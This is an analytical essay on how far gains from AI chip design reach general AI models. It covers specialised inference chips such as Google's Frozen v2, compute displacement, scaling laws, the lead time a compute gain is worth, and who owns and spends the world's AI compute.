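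Google is reportedly developing a chip, known informally as Frozen v2, that would be much less flexible than a TPU, which can run many different models. Frozen v2 would have part of Gemini's architecture, the model's fixed sequence of operations, built into its circuits. According to The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models*, employees working on the chip expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's newest TPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) explains that the savings would come from doing fewer calculations and moving less data.

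Google first planned to build Gemini's parameters into the chip as well as its architecture, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. That design reportedly came from Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist. Google dropped it because each chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and would have gone out of date too quickly. Frozen v2 would accept new parameters as long as the architecture stayed the same. Google hasn't decided how much of the architecture to fix. It plans to start using Frozen v2 chips in 2028 and to make fewer of them than TPUs.

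The abandoned design suggests a commercial limit on specialisation. New chips take years to reach data centres in large numbers, and models change faster. The more of a model a company builds into a chip, the greater the risk that the chip will be obsolete when it arrives. This gives chip owners a reason to keep some flexibility even if they never intend to change the chip's use.

If Google builds Frozen v2, the chip's direct fungibility will be close to zero. Google won't be able to fold proteins on it and probably won't be able to train models on it either. But Google will use it to run Gemini, a general model, so if a narrow design tool helps with Frozen v2, the gain will reach general AI without anyone moving compute from one use to another. The same is true of Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip. Inflexibility would block this route only if the chip were useless for general models, like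 one that can only compress video. Even then, it might free other chips by taking over their work.

### How displacement works

Suppose a lab has 100 units of general chips and uses 60 for inference and 40 for training. It then installs inference-only chips that can do 50 units of the inference work. Inference now needs only 10 of the general units, so the lab can use the other 90 for training, up from 40, even though none of the new chips can train a model.

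Suppose the lab had received 50 units of general chips instead. It would have 150 general units, and if it still used 60 for inference, it would again have 90 for training. So the restriction on the new chips doesn't change what the lab can do.

The lab may also choose to expand inference. If it always devotes 60 per cent of its compute to inference, it will use 90 of its 150 units there and 60 for training. It can do this even if the new chips can only run inference, because they can handle 50 units of the inference and the general chips the other 40. Training then rises by 20 units instead of 50. The smaller rise is due to the lab's fixed split, and would be the same if all its chips were general.

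Displacement can free only as much general compute as the lab would otherwise have devoted to the restricted use. If *S* is the capacity of the new inference-only chips and *I* is the general compute the lab would otherwise use for inference, the new chips can free at most the smaller of *S* and *I*. With 80 units of new chips and 60 units of inference to run, the lab can move all 100 general units to training, but the 20 leftover inference-only units cannot help with training directly.

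If a lab wants 60 per cent of its compute in inference, the restriction affects it only when *S* exceeds 0.6 × (100 + *S*), which happens when *S* is above 150. Until its inference-only chips exceed one and a half times its original stock, the lab can divide its compute exactly as it would if every chip were general.

The limit matters much more for narrow uses that take up little compute. A lab that uses 2 units of compute for protein folding can free at most 2 units by buying protein-only chips, however many it buys. A company with large narrow services could free more. Google, for example, runs Search, Photos and Maps on TPUs, so a chip that could only run Maps could free some TPUs for Gemini.

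The example so far assumes that the lab has enough electricity for the new chips. If it does not, it has to turn off some general chips, and the gain depends on how efficient the new ones are. Suppose the 100 units now measure power, with 60 for inference and 40 for training, and the new chips do *s* times as much inference per unit of power as the general chips. Moving 50 units of inference to the new chips then takes 50/*s* units of power and frees the other 50 − 50/*s* for training.

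| Efficiency of the new chips at inference (*s*) | Power they use | Power freed | Power for training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 85.0 |

If the new chips are no more efficient than the old ones, the lab gains nothing. The second row uses the lowest of Jalapeño's measured leads over Nvidia's chips, and the last two use the range that Google's employees expect for Frozen v2. If those projections are right, Frozen v2 could free the most power for training even though it would be the least flexible chip. Specialisation makes a chip harder to use for anything else, but it can increase the compute available for other uses by making the chip much more efficient at its own task.

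The Decoder reports that Google wants its Frozen v2 chip to ease an internal shortage of AI compute. According to The Information, the shortage has forced Google Cloud to turn away business from outside customers. Any TPUs that Frozen v2 freed could go to those customers, to other Google services or to training Gemini.

The freed chips must also be suitable for the new job. If a lab already runs its inference on TPU 8i chips, better inference chips will free 8i chips, which are awkward to use for the largest training runs. As more inference moves to specialised hardware, fewer general chips will be left to free. But the owner can still save money and electricity, and use both for training chips the next time it buys. Both kinds of chip also need memory and factory time. Specialisation therefore limits how a company can use the chips it already has much more than it limits what the company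 can buy later.

### Evidence from foreign aid

Economists who study foreign aid face the same problem. When a donor gives a government money that can only be spent on schools, the government can cut its own spending on schools and use the savings for something else, such as its army. As in the chip example, this works only up to the amount it would have spent on schools anyway, and any aid beyond that adds to school spending.

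In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu studied how governments respond to aid, using data on public spending in developing countries from 1971 to 1990. They found that governments which received cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy reduced their own spending in those areas and used the money elsewhere. Only loans for transport and communication went fully to the purpose the donors intended.

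Economists call it the flypaper effect when money stays where the donor put it. This often happens even when the simple theory predicts that a government will move the money. Ministries may defend their budgets, or officials may add a grant to what they already planned to spend. The transport loans may have stayed in transport for reasons like these. Or the governments may have been likely to spend little on such projects by themselves, in which case the theory also predicts that the loans would stay there.

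Compute could similarly stay in its original use. A team that receives inference-only chips may keep its general chips and serve more users with them, or the lab may have promised those chips to customers under long contracts. The Information reports that Google's shortage has caused tensions inside the company, so reallocating compute there may not be easy. Still, a lab's managers can probably move jobs between chips more easily than a government can move money between ministries. The aid results suggest that displacement will often be substantial and sometimes incomplete, but we can't use them to estimate what fraction of its compute a lab would move.

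### Why the limit is soft for AI

A lab does a lot of inference to train its models, so inference-only chips can also do part of the training work. The chip example leaves out this overlap by treating inference and training as separate activities.

Reinforcement learning, the method Google used for AlphaChip, is the clearest case of training that can use chips built for inference. A language model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing code or proving a theorem, and the lab then adjusts the model's parameters according to which attempts succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the compute, and only the adjustment requires a chip that can train.

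As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on it. If the lab trains on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it keeps only one attempt in eight, generation takes 16 operations per parameter for every 6 of training, or about 73 per cent of the total. Generation's share of the chips' time may be higher still, because slow memory often delays it.

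Suppose that generating attempts makes up 30 per cent of the lab's training work and that inference-only chips can do all of it. The general chips then only have to do the other 70 per cent, so 100 general units can support a total of

100 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 143

units of training work. For this, the lab needs about 103 units of inference-only chips, 60 to serve its users and 43 to generate attempts. Without this extra use for the inference-only chips, training could not go above 100. If generation made up half of the training work, the maximum would be 200.

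Google already expects customers to use its inference chip, the 8i, for some training as well. Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as a chip for both serving users and post-training, the stage after a model's first large training run. Google Cloud recommends it for reinforcement learning.

A lab can also use one model to write training data for another, for example by generating worked solutions and keeping those that pass a check. Even Google's abandoned Frozen design could have done this, since the model writing the data does not need to change. That design would not have worked for reinforcement learning, where the lab has to load new parameters after each round of training. Frozen v2 would accept new parameters, so Google could in principle use it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, though the reports only mention serving users.

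Finally, a lab can use spare inference chips to let its models reason for longer before answering. The 20 leftover units in the earlier example could improve a general model's answers this way without any further training. Inference-only chips cannot adjust a model's parameters, so a lab that had no other chips could not train new models.

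## How much general capability does the extra compute buy?

General models improve when developers give them more compute, so premise 4 holds. But the size of the improvement depends on the factor by which compute grows, and a gain of a few per cent is a very small factor. At the rate the industry now adds compute, the 0.8 per cent from the example data centre would put a lab about two days ahead of where it would otherwise be. A gain of 10 per cent would put it about three weeks ahead.

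### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model is trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss. The loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers average this over text the model has not seen before. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90 per cent has a loss of 0.11. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

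Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell with compute according to a power law. The loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much compute cut it by about 11 per cent.

Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. They tested this by training a model with 70 billion parameters on much more text than usual. It beat an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that had used the same amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of how training methods have improved, starts from Hoffmann's version of the law:

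*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. If a developer divides its compute between *N* and *D* to minimise loss, the loss above *E* is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.15. Doubling the compute then cuts the loss above *E* by about 10 per cent, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 30 per cent. Halving the loss above *E* takes roughly a hundred times the compute.

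Cutting the avoidable loss by a given percentage always requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A 10 per cent cut requires doubling it, so a lab whose last training run took 10^24 operations needs another 10^24, and a lab at 10^26 needs another 10^26. At either lab, a chip that is 10 per cent faster cuts the avoidable loss by about 1.4 per cent, and 0.8 per cent more compute cuts it by about 0.1 per cent.

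### From lower loss to greater ability

A model's loss is only an indirect guide to what it can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its loss, from its capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but capabilities can appear abruptly.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, with large error bars, that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's performance by about one standard deviation of human exam scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the top sixth. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. The estimate draws on exams for which the spread of human scores is known, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 after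 training with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute.

On this estimate, doubling the compute raises capability by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and 10 per cent more compute raises it by 0.04. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 10 per cent more compute adds 0.6 of a point and 0.8 per cent more adds 0.05 of a point. Nobody could detect a difference that small by testing the model. If a capability appears abruptly at some threshold, a gain of this size could still push a model past it, but only if the model was already so close that ordinary growth in compute would have done the same within days.

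### Effective compute

Developers also improve their algorithms, so a training run today gets more out of each operation than one did five years ago. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between how many operations a dollar buys, which depends on hardware, and how much performance those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. Both have improved quickly. In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars, and by 2021 it cost about 5 dollars.

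Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference year. If a lab uses 10^26 operations and its methods need a third as many operations as 2024 methods to reach the same loss, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 in 2024 terms. A chip-design tool raises the number of operations and a better training method raises the efficiency, and the model should benefit equally from either.

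Algorithmic efficiency is difficult to measure directly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates it by assuming that models behave as if their parameters and data grew by a fixed percentage each year, then finding the percentages that best fit the losses of real models. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Economists estimate technological progress the same way, and in both fields a mistake about the inputs makes the estimate of progress wrong too.

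### How much time a gain is worth

A gain in compute is easier to judge as a period of time, because everyone's compute is growing anyway. Suppose a lab gets *g* times as much training compute as it would otherwise have had, while the largest training runs in the industry grow by a factor of *G* every year. After *t* years, a rival on the ordinary trend has *G*^*t* times its original compute. It reaches the lab's level when *G*^*t* = *g*, so the lead time is

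*t* = ln *g* / ln *G* years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts *G* at 5 for language models since 2020, so training compute doubles every 5.2 months. The first column of results below uses that figure. The second uses 2.5, the annual growth factor for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, and the third uses 1.49, the annual growth factor for chip performance per dollar.

| Extra training compute | Lead if *G* = 5 | Lead if *G* = 2.5 | Lead if *G* = 1.49 |
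|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 38 days | 87 days |
| 20% | 41 days | 73 days | 167 days |
| Double | 5.2 months | 9.1 months | 21 months |
| Tenfold | 17 months | 30 months | 5.8 years |

Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 for the first figure. Across that range, a 10 per cent gain is worth 19 to 25 days. The 20 per cent row corresponds to the earlier example of a fleet partly renewed with much better chips, and even that gain puts a lab only about six weeks ahead.

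The first column includes growth in spending as well as improvements in chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.4, close to the 1.49 by which chips improve per dollar, so most of the growth comes from bigger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, the third column would apply, and each gain from a design tool would be worth about four times as much time.

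There are two reasons to expect *G* to fall well before that. First, developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but runs of more than nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Second, the leading labs have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI points out that once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more on how fast factories can make chips, which would bring *G* closer to the second column. If spending growth slows, a design gain that looks negligible now could matter more.

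The formula applies to a one-time gain, but a tool may improve every generation of chips. If it added 3 per cent to training compute every year, the lab would gain about 6.7 days a year on its rival and be about a month ahead after five years.

The figures in the table are too high for two further reasons. The lab gets ahead only if it spends the gain on training, not on running the same model for more customers. Progress in algorithms also shortens the lead, because it helps the rival reach the lab's level of effective compute sooner. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, the lead is ln *g* / (ln *G* + ln *a*). Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that image-recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022. If language models improve at that rate while *G* is 5, a 10 per cent gain gives a lead of only 14 days.

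### How much recent progress came from compute

The growth rate of training compute can't by itself explain how fast models have improved recently. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best score among models that answer without step-by-step reasoning rose about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year. Training compute grew along the same trend throughout. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

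In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released unusually detailed evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, loss should be a good measure of progress. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, so OpenAI must have made most of that progress after pretraining, chiefly by teaching models to reason.

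Two of those models, GPT-4o and o3, show how much the later stages of training can add. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

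In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain if pretraining stopped improving. He compared open-weight reasoning models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with the same pretraining loss but different release dates. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs' private models.

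These findings weaken the link between pretraining compute and capability much more than the link between total compute and capability. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both use a lot of compute, so a lab with better chips can use the extra compute for either. But the scaling laws above describe only pretraining, so they are a poor guide to how much capability a lab would gain from those uses.

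### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a scaling law predicts a slight slowing, because each year removes the same percentage of a shrinking amount.

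The share of this speedup that compute could explain depends on how fast OpenAI's pretraining compute was growing before. If it had been growing fivefold a year, making the loss fall seven times as fast by compute alone would have required increasing compute by a factor of about 5^7, or 78,000, in a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing by only 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1.3^7, or about 6, would be enough, and that is close to the industry's usual growth.

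gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks something like the second case is true. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, when it already had plenty of compute. OpenAI's president had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. This explanation fits the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but it is an outsider's reconstruction, and it credits research as much as compute. The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

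Google's experience in the same year points more towards compute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's earlier trend. Google DeepMind credited more compute and greater organisational investment, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, but didn't say how much each contributed. The two usually rise together, because a lab that builds a much larger model also assigns more people to it.

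The evidence suggests that compute is necessary for most of the progress but accounts for only part of it. A 10 per cent gain that provides a three-week lead in compute should therefore provide a lead of at most three weeks in capability, unless better algorithms themselves depend on more compute.

### Algorithms that need large scale

Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained a factor of less than 10, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100.

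They found much of the rest by training models at a range of sizes and comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage was modest in small models and very large in big ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that an innovation of this kind raises the exponent of the scaling law, so models with more compute benefit more.

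Suppose, as an invented example, that the avoidable loss falls with compute to the power −0.10 under an old method and −0.12 under a new one, and that both do equally well at some small starting scale. With a thousand times that much compute, switching to the new method reduces loss as much as using 4 times more compute with the old one. With a million times as much, it matches a 16-fold increase. A lab using the new method also gains more from better chips, because a 10 per cent increase in compute has the same effect as a 12 per cent increase under the old method.

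*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version. The usual model makes capability the product of algorithms and training compute, *C* = *A* × *T*. The paper considers replacing it with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. If algorithms are ahead of compute, so that *A* is larger than *T*, capability equals *T*^2. Better algorithms then add nothing until the lab has more compute, and 10 per cent more compute raises capability by 21 per cent. In that situation a chip-design tool would be about twice as valuable as the usual model implies. If compute is ahead of algorithms, 10 per cent more compute raises capability by the usual 10 per cent.

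Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of chips or energy could slow algorithmic progress as well as training. This would strengthen premise 4 considerably, because some of what researchers credit to algorithms would depend on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their labs were building ever larger models, and with less compute they might have looked for different ones. The transformer also accounts for so much of the measured effect that it's hard to know whether the next important innovation will depend on scale in the same way.

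### Data, staff and experiments

More compute may achieve little if a lab is short of data or skilled people. Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that developers have enough training data. They also note that a large training run is a difficult engineering project, so a company that owns the chips may still fail to produce a powerful model.

Under Hoffmann's law, a shortage of data would reduce the gains from extra compute. When a lab divides its compute optimally between model size and data, limited data causes about 55 per cent of the avoidable loss and limited model size causes the other 45 per cent. If the lab can't get more data, it can only use extra compute to build larger models. Ten times the compute then removes about 25 per cent of the avoidable loss, instead of the 30 per cent it would remove with more data. The next tenfold increase removes only 15 per cent of what is left,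 and no amount of compute can remove the part due to limited data.

A shortage of new data hardly reduces the benefit of a small increase in compute. With 10 per cent more compute, the lab removes about 1.4 per cent of the avoidable loss whether or not it can get more data, because when compute is split almost optimally between model size and data, it makes little difference which of the two grows. Limited data is therefore a strong objection to expecting large gains from a hundredfold increase in compute, but a weak one when the increase is the few per cent that present design tools might provide. The objection does apply to small increases if the lab ran short of data long ago and its models are already too large for the text it has. Labs can partly make up such a shortage by having models write training data, which also takes compute.

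Staff and algorithms depend on compute too, since researchers find better methods largely by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how the largest developers use their chips, and counts research as a separate use from training and inference. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of these experiments have to be large, because an innovation that depends on scale may look unimpressive in a small model and a lab could wrongly discard it.

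A lab could use the extra compute from a better chip design for research instead of a bigger training run. With 10 per cent more compute it could run 10 per cent more experiments, or the same number at a slightly larger scale. It won't necessarily make discoveries 10 per cent faster, because researchers still have to think of good experiments and interpret the results. The benefit is largest where people are waiting for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds it plausible that such waiting will hold back AI research more in future than it has so far.

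## Who gets to spend the gain?

Five leading developers of general models use around 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, and at least two of them are adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Part of almost any design gain will therefore reach general AI, and premise 5 holds to that extent. Who owns the design tool determines how large that part is and whether it puts anyone ahead. An AI developer that makes its own chips can keep the gain, while a chip seller or tool vendor passes it on to many competing firms. Design gains as small as today's would not let anyone dominate the others.

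### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe AI development as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance, such as a low loss. In symbols,

*b* = f_h(*i*) and *p* = f_a(*b*), so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)).

Here *i* is the money a developer invests in training compute, *b* is the number of operations that money buys, and *p* is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h represents the price performance of hardware, in operations per dollar, and f_a represents the efficiency of the algorithms.

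A chip-design tool affects only f_h. If a tool makes chips 10 per cent faster at the same price, a lab that could afford 10^26 operations gets 1.1 × 10^26. The number of operations is the only input to f_a, so the lab's model will be equally good whether the 10 per cent came from human engineers, a narrow tool or a general model.

In practice, hardware and algorithms are less separate than this. The switch to less precise arithmetic, for example, needed changes to training methods as well as to chips. The best algorithm may therefore depend on what kind of chip a lab has, but it doesn't depend on where the chip's design came from.

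People's choices enter the model through *i*. When chips improve by 10 per cent, a developer can spend as much as before and train with more operations, or it can buy the same number of operations and spend about 9 per cent less. Premise 5 fails if the developer buys the same number and spends the savings outside AI. But the leading labs are spending more every year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

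### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked who would benefit if AI could learn from less data. They distinguished two effects, which Pilz and colleagues later applied to compute. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level with the resources it already has.

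Suppose a large investor spends 1 billion dollars on training, a medium-sized company spends 100 million, and a university group spends 10 million. A new capability, X, takes 2 × 10^27 operations. The table shows how many operations each can afford as chips improve, with an asterisk where that is enough for X. All the numbers are invented.

| Operations per dollar | Large investor | Medium-sized company | University group |
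|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^27 * | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^28 * | 2 × 10^27 * | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^29 * | 2 × 10^28 * | 2 × 10^27 * |

The large investor reaches X first, when chips become twice as good. The company has to wait for a further tenfold improvement, which would take almost six years if it came only from chips improving at their recent rate of 49 per cent a year. By then the large investor can buy ten times the compute X requires and has probably discovered other capabilities. Pilz and colleagues give GPT-4 as a real example. It was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it had mathematical and coding abilities that earlier models lacked.

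The example holds budgets fixed, but large investors have also increased theirs much faster than others have. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 three years later.

Smaller actors can catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute hardly helps the leader but helps everyone else approach the same level. General models have no such ceiling in sight, and a small difference in their performance may be worth a lot. Tucker and colleagues point out that a self-driving car becomes a mass product only once it passes some threshold of performance, so an improvement that gets only one or two firms past the threshold makes the industry more concentrated. Large firms also earn more from the same improvement. If better AI makes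 users 5 per cent more active, the firm with the most users gains the most revenue.

So far the model assumes that everyone gets the better chips. If only one lab has them, its rivals get neither effect. For that lab, getting 10 per cent more operations per dollar is equivalent to having a 10 per cent larger compute budget, so a rival can match it by spending 10 per cent more, if there are chips to buy. OpenAI's compute budget was due to triple in 2026, and at that rate a budget grows by 10 per cent in about a month.

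If every lab gets the gain, none of them pulls ahead, but they all reach their next level of capability sooner. Spreading the gain is therefore better for people who worry mainly about one company dominating the rest, but it doesn't address the worry that general AI will arrive too early, because more developers benefit.

### Who holds the compute

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly 25 per cent, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent from cloud companies.

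In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers of general models were using in December 2025, counting research, training and inference:

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
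| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The world's working AI compute at that time was about 16 million if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used roughly 38 to 51 per cent of it.

Some of the rest also runs general models, for smaller developers and for users of open-weight models. But a lot goes to narrower systems, such as image generators, biology models and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Recommendation systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. They bring in advertising revenue, so Meta has a good reason to keep giving them chips.

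These shares describe chips already installed, but a design gain comes with new chips. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. If the world starts with 100 units, it adds 200 in the first year. The two labs add 60 of these, or 30 per cent of the new compute. At these rates, their share of the total would double within two and a half years. OpenAI did quadruple its compute in both 2024 and 2025.

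Compute also goes to whoever will pay most for it, even between rivals. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to 15 billion dollars a year. When a company is short of compute, its managers have to choose between uses. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company's first priority is having enough chips to compete in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI).

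The first section used *f* for the fraction of extra compute that goes to general models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, *f* is close to 1 because they use compute for little else. Across the industry, it is at least about 0.4. If every data centre had the 0.8 per cent gain from the earlier example, the five developers would receive extra compute equal to about 0.3 per cent of the world total, plus any compute that displacement freed for them.

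### If an AI developer owns the tool

Google and OpenAI both design chips and train general models. When such a company improves its chips, its managers decide which teams get them, and it doesn't have to buy the gain from anyone. Pilz and colleagues expect internal teams to pay less than outside customers and to get new hardware earlier, which increases the company's lead over smaller developers.

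Google sells competitors access to its chips. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its compute from Google. In the second quarter of 2026, Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time. Hale (2026) reports in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* that Oracle plans to offer them in its cloud from 2027. Even OpenAI plans to buy some, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*.

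A rival that buys TPUs gets the benefit of Google's design, less whatever profit Google adds to the price, but it has to wait until Google is willing to deliver. Pichai said that sales would depend partly on how many chips Google needed for its own frontier models, and Google still keeps most TPUs to use itself or rent out. Google can therefore use improved chips before the rivals it sells them to.

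OpenAI has no plans to sell its Jalapeño chip. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that the company needs so many chips he couldn't imagine when it would have any to spare. But OpenAI may not be able to keep all of them. Broadcom reportedly insisted that Microsoft guarantee to buy 40 per cent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. A company that needs partners to pay for and build its chip may have to share the benefit with them.

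Rivals can also design a comparable chip themselves, but this takes years. OpenAI took about 16 months from its first hires to tape-out and will have taken about 40 to reach large volumes. Shan and colleagues consider it unusual for a company's first chip to be competitive, so most imitators will probably need a second attempt. Anthropic confirmed only in August 2026 that it was looking into designing its own chip. A developer could therefore keep a private design gain for years, but a gain of a few per cent would not grow in that time unless the developer used it to make further improvements.

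### If a chip seller owns the tool

Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, so it would profit from a design gain mainly through prices. In the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of 115.8 billion dollars and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, which means that producing what it sold cost about a quarter of what customers paid. Suppose a chip costs 25 to make and sells for 100, and a design tool makes it 10 per cent faster at no extra manufacturing cost. Nvidia can then choose how much of the benefit to keep:

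| New price | Nvidia's gross profit per chip | Extra compute per dollar for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 10% |
| 105 | 80 | 4.8% |
| 110 | 85 | none |

At a price of 110, Nvidia takes the entire gain in money. The effect on compute depends on what limits sales. If buyers have fixed budgets, they buy about 9 per cent fewer chips and end up with the same compute as they would have had without the gain. If factories are already making all the chips they can and customers are willing to pay more, data centres get the same number of chips, each 10 per cent faster, so the world gets the extra compute even though Nvidia gets all the profit. The strong demand of 2026 looks more like the second case.

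Some of Nvidia's profit leaves the AI industry. The company returned 28.1 billion dollars in the same quarter to shareholders, who can spend it on anything. Other money goes into making more chips. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from 279 to 390 billion dollars, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

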